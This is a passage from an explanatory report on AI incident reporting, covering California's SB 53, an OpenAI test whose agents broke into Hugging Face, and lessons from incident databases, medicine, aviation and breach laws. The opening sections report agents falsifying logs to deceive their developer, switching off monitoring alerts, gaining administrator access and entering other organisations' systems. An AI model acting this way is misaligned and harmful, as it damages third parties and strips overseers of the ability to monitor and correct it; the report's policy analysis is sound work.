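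SB 53 also has a reporting category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, even if no one is injured. According to KQED, the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but this is debatable. The exclusion covers tests designed to provoke such deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability. Agents that falsified their logs during the test arguably deceived OpenAI in a way the exclusion doesn't cover. In that case, OpenAI would have had to report the event if the deception also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgement. It is unclear from the public accounts of the hearing how the Office of Emergency Services dealt with this point.

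Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said that no frontier company had met SB 53's reporting thresholds when the law passed. She added, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." An office that receives no reports cannot easily tell whether nothing reportable has happened or companies are hiding incidents. The intrusion became public because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to announce it.

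OpenAI filed an incident report with Europe's AI Office about a German wiki that its agents had hijacked in May, as The Next Web reported. It also informed the office about the Hugging Face intrusion. The office does not appear to have published any serious incident report, and the AI Act does not require it to, so outsiders can't tell whether the office classified either event as a serious incident.

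### More disclosures followed

The day before its Hugging Face announcement, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Within days of the Hugging Face announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covered further disclosures.

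Publicity seems to have encouraged companies to look for similar events and admit to them. Incident reporting is supposed to produce this kind of learning, and here it happened without a legal duty in California. But the companies decided what to disclose and when. The public learned about the German wiki only when Reuters reported on it months later. KQED noted in July that Google DeepMind, xAI and several other developers had disclosed nothing comparable, though this did not mean that they had had no incidents.

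On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose such hacks. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

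The word "could" makes this proposal broader than the current law because it would include near misses, but the proposal is narrow in other respects. It would cover the Hugging Face intrusion but probably not an attack on OpenAI's own systems, since OpenAI is not a third party. It might not cover a hijacked public website that held nothing confidential, and it would not cover a chatbot that encourages a user to take a dangerous dose. The published accounts describe a duty to monitor but don't make clear whether developers would have to tell the state what they found.

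OpenAI had opposed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports an expert's view that the new rules could help OpenAI keep its lead, because smaller competitors would find them harder to afford. Such an advantage would not make the proposal wrong. Calvin, who has often criticised the company, welcomed its acknowledgement that a model can be dangerous before release. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, and no amendment appears to have followed.

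Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the intrusion. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, so OpenAI would have had less control over whether anyone examined its safety practices.

### California's subpoenas and lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco. He alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

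The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It describes some of these incidents by type, including unauthorised access to foreign government databases with sensitive health information and agents gaining administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. The publicly reported allegations do not make clear what OpenAI counted as a loss of control, how long a period the figure covers, or how many of the incidents affected anyone outside the company. Even so, the number is far higher than the public disclosures suggested.

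OpenAI denies that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' behaviour (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying such behaviour. He also said that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office. OpenAI also told CNBC that it had notified the affected organisations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI did not address the figure of 80 in either published reply.

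Bonta's main claims against OpenAI are that it misled the public about its safeguards and endangered others by testing dangerous models without adequate controls. He is not suing the company for failing to report an incident. His suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance law, which allows the state to act against dangers to the community.

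These laws cover conduct that SB 53 does not, but they have drawbacks as a substitute for a reporting duty. An attorney general can use them only after learning that something has happened, and a lawsuit can take years. The deception claim also depends on what a company has promised, so a developer that had said less about its safety measures would be harder to sue. But the lawsuit lets California use discovery, which may produce the records that the subpoenas did not.

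Smalley reports that Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalties would total $200,000 for each of the two OpenAI entities he names. Counting the number of people misled could produce a much larger sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices at issue. He is also seeking a court order that would force OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which could matter more to the company than the penalties under either count.

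Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Boone notes that Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. The Garante had similarly used OpenAI's message to users against it. Regulators can hardly be expected to ignore public admissions, but other developers may conclude that the company that disclosed the most was the one that got sued. A legal duty to report would weaken that incentive to stay silent, because developers could also be penalized for not reporting.

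### Was the threshold too high?

The Office of Emergency Services defends the current rule, and told Mission Local that the law does not aim to bring every security problem at an AI developer to the state's attention. Companies deal with attempted break-ins all the time. Police who handle child abuse reports already struggle to pick out the urgent ones, and a state office could have the same trouble if developers reported every fault in a test environment.

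Other laws cover some of these events. Hacking can be a crime, and California requires companies to disclose certain data breaches, but that duty falls on the company that was hacked. Hugging Face could report that somebody had entered its systems, but at first it could not know that the intruder was a model that another company was testing. Only OpenAI could supply that fact, and SB 53 did not require it to do so.

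The case against the threshold is stronger if the purpose of SB 53 is to learn about risks early. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on the law, describes this as the law's central aim, with companies disclosing evidence about a fast-changing technology so that the government can make better policy. An autonomous attack on another company, which the developer noticed only after the victim did, is that kind of evidence. If companies have to report only after an injury, the government gets this evidence too late.

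The Carnegie report predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and more consequential. It urges California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious ones. The state also has to decide how to sort incident reports, but under the current reporting threshold, the Office of Emergency Services may have nothing to sort except reports from the public. Several contributors to the Carnegie report have a stake in the outcome. One has since joined the office, one works at Anthropic, and an adviser works at OpenAI.

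The figure of 80 also weakens the argument about volume. Even if five developers each sent that many reports in a year, the office would receive about 400, or eight a week, which a small team could read. The burden would be far greater if developers also had to report every attempt that their test environments had contained.

California could separate the two by asking whether a model acted against its developer's instructions on someone else's system. That would include the attack on Hugging Face, the German wiki and the foreign health databases. It would leave out stolen passwords and failed escapes, which developers could count in a yearly summary. The office would still have to decide which reports needed an urgent response, but it would no longer depend on a company's goodwill to learn of such events.

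### What a failed test shows about public chat systems

The Hugging Face intrusion is poor evidence of how ChatGPT behaves with the public. OpenAI had switched off safety filters to measure how well its models could hack, and one of the models was not yet released. The agents were working through a long technical task, not talking to a person. Nobody can turn 80 losses of control in testing into a failure rate for conversations, because the models and tasks differ.

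The incident is better evidence about OpenAI. The company ran the test on its own systems, where it could record everything without intruding on users' privacy, yet it still learned of the attack from the victim. That is a reason to ask for proof when a provider says it monitors public chats well. It doesn't prove that such monitoring fails, because OpenAI uses different tools to detect dangerous conversations and most users aren't trying to falsify its logs.

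Both incidents were also easier for outsiders to notice than harm from an ordinary private conversation usually is. In 2023, users saw strangers' chat titles on their own screens. In 2026, the victim was a technology company with its own security staff and records.

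## What do counts of AI incidents show?

Authorities don't publish the mandatory incident reports they receive, so anyone who wants to know whether AI systems are causing more harm has to rely on public databases, which draw mainly on news stories. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, an open archive launched in 2020, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

### Who decides what counts

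The AI Incident Database depends on people who send in articles. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them. Most contributors submit stories they happen to come across.

Human editors then apply the tests in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). The tests require a specific event, alleged harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. The harm must also be unlikely to have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

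To count a chatbot's false or offensive reply as an incident, editors look for a consequence beyond the reply itself, such as a user who relied on it or suffered psychological injury. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and a pharmacist catches the error, that can count as near harm because someone outside the system intervened, but it usually doesn't count if the chatbot's own safeguard blocks the reply.

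The OECD's monitor uses language models to identify AI incidents in the news. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini discards AI-related events that seem irrelevant, and GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. OpenAI's models therefore help determine whether a story about ChatGPT counts as an incident. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

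The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate entry. A lawsuit over a death involving a chat system may come many months after the death. The AI Incident Database attaches the lawsuit to the existing incident, while the monitor may count the death again.

The monitor depends entirely on news coverage, though the OECD plans to add public submissions and court rulings. Most submissions to the AI Incident Database are news articles, though it also accepts court filings, academic papers and social media posts.

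### The latest totals

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 in January 2026, its highest monthly count until then. By mid-September the monitor held about 17,600 incidents and hazards, according to the OECD.

Totals for past years change as editors add older cases. TechRound reported an earlier count of 346 incidents for 2025, just over half of which (179) were deepfakes.

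Neither database appears to publish a yearly share for chat systems. The best available indication is Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), which sorts recent additions by theme. Of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, 11 (7%) are in a group on chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangers in personal relationships. This is an imprecise measure of the chatbot share, because other groups also contain chatbot failures, such as false quotations that Claude reportedly produced for a court filing, and one of the 11 concerns an AI-generated video.

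At least eight of those 11 events happened in 2024 or 2025. One is Alice Carrier's suicide in July 2025, which the database added in the same quarter that her mother sued OpenAI. A rise in additions can therefore reflect new attention to old events.

In another example from Atherton, reports of AI-generated videos about Kosovo's election led him to search local coverage for earlier cases, which produced a cluster of incidents from Kosovo. Anyone who compared countries by these additions would partly be measuring where he had looked.

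### Four problems with raw counts

The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use AI systems, how often that use causes harm, and what share of the harm reaches the database. Mengesha and colleagues identify four problems with raw counts and propose a remedy for each.

A system can have a higher incident count because it is more dangerous or because people use it more. Suppose a database records 100 incidents one year and 150 the next, while use doubles. Incidents per unit of use fall by a quarter, because 150 incidents at twice the use is equivalent to 75 at the original level. Separate estimates of harm and *exposure*, the opportunity for harm to occur, make it possible to calculate a rate by dividing harm by exposure.

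Dividing incidents by usage works well for self-driving cars because American operators have to report certain crashes. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 such reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. But they estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so reported crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

Counts also change when the share of incidents that gets reported changes. If 1,000 incidents happen every year and the share that reaches the database rises from 10% to 15%, the count rises from 100 to 150. Mengesha and colleagues recommend comparing trends instead of absolute numbers, because a constant bias cancels out. This works less well for chat systems, because lawsuits and editors' searches can change the bias from year to year.

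The OECD tries to correct for media interest by dividing the number of incidents by the number of all AI-related events in the news. The OECD reports on its website that this share has fallen, while *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a conference presentation of the monitor's data, describes it as stable. Neither result shows whether AI is becoming safer to use, because a wave of articles about AI companies' stock prices would lower the share without making any chatbot safer.

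A third problem is vague categories. "Chatbots and self-harm" could refer to deaths, attempts or bad replies. Mengesha and colleagues therefore require analysts to specify who is at risk, what exposes them to that risk, which harm to count and over what period.

Finally, people mistake missing data for an absence of harm. The remedy is to grade the evidence, from direct measurement through combinations of partial sources to expert estimates, and to give no estimate if the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms or for deepfake scams.

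### A worked example on self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to conversations in which American users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked how often the chat system encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them. In the table, a "bad reply" is one that did either.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
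| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in the monitor, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% |

Entries in the monitor rose almost tenfold, but the estimated number of bad replies rose only about 1.7 times, and their rate fell by almost half. Removing duplicates and general stories also reduces the 77 entries to three cases. In the AI Incident Database, by contrast, a single entry can represent thousands of conversations. For example, one of its 12 entries for 2025 covers OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

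The estimates in the millions rely heavily on OpenAI's data. Mengesha and colleagues applied the company's figure of 0.15% of weekly users to American users of all chat systems. They then multiplied the resulting number of conversations by failure rates derived from OpenAI's tests: about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

The falling rate in the last row is therefore just OpenAI's test results averaged over each year. Because those tests were deliberately hard, 4 million is probably too high. Other companies' chatbots may have improved less than OpenAI's. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium, and their model gives 59% weight to the conclusion that use is rising while harm per use is falling. Their example is good evidence that raw counts mislead, but it is a weak basis for estimating how many people received a bad reply.

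### Definitions, forms and company policies do not match

Better counts would require organisations to record the same facts. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared definitions, reporting templates and the published policies of 11 AI companies, and found little consistency.

The definitions differ mainly on whether harm must have occurred. A dangerous dose that a pharmacist catches could be an incident in the AI Incident Database and a hazard in the OECD's monitor, but it would not be a serious incident under EU law. Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. The definitions don't specify this, so a chatbot that gives the same bad advice to 10,000 people could count as one incident or 10,000.

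The reporting templates cover different facts. The European Commission's draft focuses on identifying the product and its version, while the OECD's has more questions about how people were using the system and whether several AI systems interacted. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, asks for detailed technical documents in its template. The Commission also asks for an end date but does not define it, so one company might give the day it fixed the fault and another the day the harm stopped.

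Six of the 11 companies clearly describe a channel for reporting problems, and about half describe a dedicated process for responding to incidents. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA clearly describe a way to trace their systems' outputs or monitor them in other companies' products. Meta's policy contains no clear commitment to any of the practices that Sidhu and colleagues looked for. But the researchers read only public safety frameworks, and the companies may do more than they describe there.

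Sidhu and colleagues propose that a first report ask only for what the reporter can reasonably know, and that each answer be marked as known, estimated or unknown. Follow-up reports would carry the same identification number, so that nobody counts them as new incidents.

The OECD created its 29-item common reporting framework to make reports comparable across countries. According to the OECD, governments can use it and still tailor their responses to national law. So far the main user seems to be the OECD itself, whose monitor fills in some of the fields from news articles. The planned public submissions would also follow it. No government appears to require companies to use the framework, and the European Commission has drafted its own templates.

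Even a shared form would not make people give the same answers. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers used the same reports and instructions to rate the severity of harm in ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents is a small sample, but a claim that *serious* incidents are rising depends on severity ratings like these.

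### Estimating what both lists miss

Researchers can use two incomplete lists of incidents to estimate how many are missing from both. The method, *capture-recapture*, comes from counting wild animals. A biologist marks some fish, releases them, and later checks how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose one database lists 200 incidents, another lists 150, and 60 appear in both. The first database contains 60 of the second's 150 incidents, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 200 / 0.4 = 500. The usual formula gives the same result:

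```
estimated total = 200 × 150 / 60 = 500
```

The two lists together contain 290 different incidents (200 + 150 − 60) out of an estimated 500, so about 210 are missing from both. The first list contains about 40% of all incidents, the second 30%, and the two combined 58%.

The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. That assumption fails if both lists draw on the same newspapers. Suppose 1,000 incidents happened but only 500 reached the press. One list includes 200 of those 500, the other includes 150, and by chance they share 60. The formula again gives 500, which is only the number of incidents that reached the press. The first list actually captured 20% of the 1,000 incidents.

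Matching errors can instead raise the estimate. If an analyst fails to match 20 of the 60 shared incidents because the databases describe them differently, the estimate rises to 750. The analyst would also have to remove duplicates from the OECD's monitor before making the estimate.

Mengesha and colleagues cite the epidemiological work on this method, but nobody appears to have published such an estimate for the two AI databases. Because the databases share many of their sources, the estimate would probably be too low. A second list drawn from coroners' files or hospital records would be more useful, if coroners or hospital staff had asked about chatbots.

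### Could providers' logs fill the gap?

News-based databases best capture sudden, dramatic events with an identifiable victim. Harm from chat systems is often private, because people rarely tell journalists what they asked a chatbot. It can also be gradual. A user who becomes dependent on a companion chatbot over a year may have no single event to report, and the AI Incident Database requires one.

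Other harm is hard to attribute. Someone who takes the wrong medicine on a chatbot's advice may never suspect the chatbot, and a doctor may not ask about it. Harm outside English-speaking countries is also less likely to be recorded, although the OECD's monitor covers news in several languages.

Providers' logs could help most with private harm, because they contain the conversations that nobody reports. They could also show gradual changes in an account over months, if the user has not deleted the chats. OpenAI's 0.15% estimate already gives outsiders a measure of exposure that collected news stories could not provide. By May 2026, Google had not published a comparable figure for Gemini, the second most widely used chat system.

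A provider could publish the failure rate in a random sample of real conversations every quarter, using the same method each time. That would be much better evidence than tests on difficult examples. As with summaries of chats, an outside body would need to check some of the original conversations.

Automatic monitoring also misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were technical faults, which should be easier for software to detect than bad advice.

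Logs also can't show whether anyone took a dangerous dose that a chatbot recommended. Finding out would require asking users or matching the logs with medical records, which would create its own serious privacy risk. Mengesha and colleagues recommend using surveys alongside data from providers to capture harms that are too private for people to report.

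## What has incident reporting achieved in other industries?

Nobody has published the share of harm from chat systems that providers notice, or the share they report. Other industries have collected incident reports for decades. Researchers have measured how much some of these reporting systems miss and, for data breaches, whether reporting reduces harm. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues treat the reporting systems in health care and transport as a model for AI in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*.

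### Most drug reactions go unreported

Once a medicine is on sale, regulators learn about side effects largely through *spontaneous reporting*, in which doctors, pharmacists and patients report reactions they suspect. To estimate how many reactions go unreported, researchers detect reactions another way, such as by monitoring hospital patients, and then check how many of those reactions were reported.

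A 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir combined 37 such studies from 12 countries. A later paper, *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, summarises its results. The studies gave 43 estimates of the share of detected reactions that nobody had reported, with a median of 94%. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

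The review is now 20 years old, and its median combines results from very different countries and methods. Reporting rates also depend heavily on local practice. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Over six years, doctors reported 4% of 674 cases to the national programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions.

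A reporting system that misses 94% of drug reactions can still be useful, because a handful of reports may be enough to alert a regulator to a rare and distinctive reaction. But such a system is a poor guide to trends. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, serious reactions reported to the US drug regulator rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than outpatient prescriptions. Because most reactions go unreported, a small change in how often doctors report them could have produced much of that rise.

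### Hospitals missed about half of the harm they caused

*Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), examined whether hospitals notice when their own care harms patients. Its reviewers found 299 harm events among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018 and were on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. In 2023 they asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting or other surveillance systems had captured these events, and found that the hospitals had missed half of them.

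Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports on 266 harm events, based on replies from 154 hospitals. The hospitals had captured 94 of the events (35%) and missed 49%. Reviewers could not tell whether the other 16% had been captured, so the true capture rate was between 35% and 51%. Hospitals were no better at capturing severe harm than temporary harm.

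In 46% of the missed cases, staff did not think the event counted as harm, often because the hospital defined harm narrowly. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that 20% of the missed events were hard to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease. Only 8% of the missed events were ones staff agreed they should have captured.

Few of the captured events led to changes. Of the 48 on which the reviewers had enough information, hospitals had investigated 17, and 11 had led to improvements such as training or closer monitoring. If those 48 are typical, only 8% to 12% of all harm events, including those not captured, led to a change.

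Hospitals also broke reporting rules. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had reported only five of the 15 captured events that federal or state rules required them to report to an outside body. They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79 captured events. A legal duty may therefore have raised the reporting rate from 9% to 33%, though the numbers are small and the two groups of events probably differed in severity.

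In 2012, the HHS inspector general had found that hospitals missed 86% of harm events, according to the publisher TechTarget. The later figure of 49% is not directly comparable, because the earlier study covered only incident reporting systems, while the later one also counted other kinds of surveillance. In November 2025, the inspector general closed a recommendation that the health agency had not carried out. The recommendation was for the agency to make sure that hospital inspectors prioritized holding hospitals accountable for patient harm.

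### Breach laws seem to reduce identity theft slightly

None of the medical studies shows whether reporting makes patients safer. Data breach laws offer a better test because American states adopted them at different times, which lets researchers compare states with a law to those still without one.

*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimates that disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average, based on identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. A manuscript version gives 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. Romanosky and colleagues compared all 50 states over 16 half-year periods and controlled for income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud.

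The estimate is fragile. In *Evaluating data breach disclosure laws* (2010), Romanosky writes that a first version of the study, with data up to 2006, found no significant effect. In the manuscript, the effect is only marginally significant when the outcome is complaints per 100,000 people. The complaints also cover every kind of identity theft, including cases that begin with a stolen wallet. A law could also increase complaints by making people more aware of identity theft. Romanosky and colleagues tried to correct for this by counting newspaper articles about identity theft, and the result held.

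They deliberately did not count breaches, because a disclosure law raises the number of known breaches even if security improves. New reporting duties will have the same effect on counts of AI incidents.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) tested individual provisions with nearly two decades of data. For each state that adopted a provision, Kesari built a weighted average of other states that closely matched its complaint rate before the change, then compared the two afterward. The table shows the estimated effects on identity theft complaints.

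| Provision | Change in complaints |
|---|---|
| A state's first breach law | −5.6% |
| Companies must also tell a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Companies must also tell credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Companies must notify within a fixed time | −9.3% |
| Companies must disclose even breaches they consider low-risk | About +5% |

The last result may mean that people ignore warnings when they get too many, or that warnings prompt more people to complain. The result could also explain why Romanosky and colleagues found that stricter laws worked no better. Their definition of a strict law combined a low threshold for disclosure with a right to sue. Kesari associates the low threshold with more complaints and the right to sue with slightly fewer.

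Kesari's method also can't show why a provision works, and its comparison states could be less useful if national companies apply one state's rules everywhere. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether breach laws are effective "far from settled". The evidence supports a modest benefit and gives some reason to send reports to a regulator as well as to the people affected.

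That benefit depends partly on what people can do with a warning. Someone whose bank details leak can block new loans in their name before a thief uses the details. A notice does little for someone who has already followed a chatbot's dangerous advice, though other users could benefit if the provider fixes the fault.

### Aviation separates reports from punishment

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is the best-known voluntary scheme. A pilot who misunderstands an instruction and flies at the wrong altitude can report it to NASA, which runs the system but does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the details that identify the reporter. The aviation regulator, the FAA, cannot use the report to punish the pilot unless it concerns an accident or a crime. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually also avoid a fine or licence suspension.

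*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as the gold standard for voluntary reporting. ASRS has received over two million reports since the 1970s, regularly warns the industry about hazards, and has uncovered information that no other source provided. Wei and Heim attribute its success to confidentiality, protection from punishment, and the FAA's decision to involve the industry in the design.

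This evidence doesn't show how many accidents ASRS has prevented. The system began nationwide all at once, so researchers have no comparison group of American pilots without it. Aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades, and the FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes of its own. As with AI incidents, the number of reports isn't enough to tell.

An attempt to copy ASRS for railways failed. NASA also runs the railway system, with similar confidentiality, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Protection from punishment evidently doesn't persuade companies to take part if they see no benefit in it.

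Wei and Heim doubt that the model would transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Another of the FAA's programmes depends on labour unions, which barely exist in AI companies. General-purpose AI causes harm in many industries at once, so reports would come from many more kinds of organisation. The close cooperation that helped in aviation could also give AI companies too much influence over their regulator.

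### Cruise left the worst part out of its crash reports

In 2021, the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, made it compulsory for companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. These reports made it possible to calculate the falling crash rate per mile described earlier, but their reliability depends on the companies' own accounts.

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise had video of the whole event, but its first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging.

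Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024. In November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. California's utilities regulator imposed another penalty of $112,500 for withholding information. The most damaging sanction had come much earlier, when the state's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the crash.

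The case shows that a duty to report does not guarantee a complete report, even after a serious injury on a public street. Authorities could correct the record because the crash left a victim, witnesses and a video they knew to ask for. If a chat provider described a suicide case to the AI Office but left out the chatbot's worst reply, the office might have no reason to suspect it existed.

Carmakers had exploited unclear rules before. Wei and Heim cite earlier investigations in which NHTSA had not clearly defined which documents about safety defects it wanted. Manufacturers gave confusing answers or denied that a problem affected safety. One later recalled its cars over a problem it had said did not affect safety.

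### Seven design choices for AI

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, dams, pesticides and rail. They derived seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system for general-purpose AI has to make.

| Choice | Options | What other industries suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Few systems do both well, so separate ones may be better |
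| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, others | Use several channels, because each group sees different events |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Share safety lessons widely, but handle security flaws with care |
| How far the danger has developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | Collect near misses, which are far more common than harm |
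| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Require reports of severe harm and invite reports of the rest |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Protect individuals; companies usually report under their own names |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Investigate reports and check that corrections work |

The choice of who receives reports affects most of the other choices. A regulator that can impose fines is well suited to receive mandatory reports, but people may not trust it with voluntary ones. It may also prefer not to hear about failures that reflect badly on its own work. A body without enforcement powers avoids both problems. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every AI evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacks the power to act on its findings. This could be an advantage if such a body collected confidential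 reports, as NASA does.

The argument for reporting near misses is that they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. A system that accepted only reports of major harm would have excluded nearly all of these incidents. But if a system accepts every report, complaints about slow replies or unwanted refusals could bury the few that matter.

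Wei and Heim also found that consumers mostly complain to whoever is closest to them. In a European survey, 81% of people who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a public authority. The deployer of a chat system would hear first, as in the invented bank case, so its staff need an easy way to pass reports on. The US Coast Guard runs a centre that accepts reports of many kinds of accident and sends each one to the right agency. By contrast, American companies that suffer a cyberattack face at least 45 federal reporting requirements from 22 agencies.

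### Do penalties produce more reports?

India's AI governance guidelines, published by its electronics ministry in November 2025, propose a national database of AI incidents that would encourage organisations to report without fear of penalties. California and the EU, by contrast, can fine companies that fail to report incidents. India's database has not yet produced public results that would allow a comparison of the two approaches.

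A simple calculation shows when a fine for silence should work. Suppose that an incident would cost a company an amount C in lawsuits and lost customers if it became known, whether the company reported it or someone else exposed it. The chance of exposure is p, and the fine for silence is F. A report costs the company C, while silence costs it p × (C + F) on average. Reporting is cheaper if

```
F > C × (1 − p) / p
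```

If C is $10 million, the fine has to exceed these amounts:

| Chance that someone else exposes the incident | Fine needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | $1.1 million |
| 50% | $10 million |
| 10% | $90 million |
| 1% | $990 million |

California's maximum of $1 million would be too low in every row. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum would be €600 million, which could be enough at 10% but not at 1%. Actual fines can also be far below the maximum. OpenAI, for example, was fined €320,000 for not notifying the Italian authority, and a court later annulled the fine.

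Real companies have other motives, including concern for their users and fear that an employee will disclose the incident. But the calculation shows why fines suit events that outsiders are likely to discover, such as crashes, deaths that lead to lawsuits, and attacks on other companies. For private conversations, raising the chance of discovery helps more than raising the fine. If audits increased that chance from 1% to 10%, the fine needed would fall by more than 90%.

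Protection works by lowering C. It should help most when the reporter is an individual who fears losing a job or licence, and when nobody was hurt. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Some companies also keep fewer records if they expect opponents to use them in court. A chat provider could lawfully do the same by shortening its retention periods.

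Protecting a company that reports an incident is harder to justify after severe harm. Protecting pilots who report mistakes does little to weaken injured passengers' claims, because the protection doesn't cover accidents. But if a chat provider could shield its records of a suicide by reporting it, the family would lose evidence. A fairer rule would protect the report but let courts examine the conversation and the company's safety decisions.

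Penalties and protection also affect the quality of reports. Fining companies that fail to report encourages them to report too much, as online services do with suspected child abuse material, or to send only the minimum the law requires. Protecting those who report encourages them to be frank, but only some choose to report, so the reports can't show how common a problem is.

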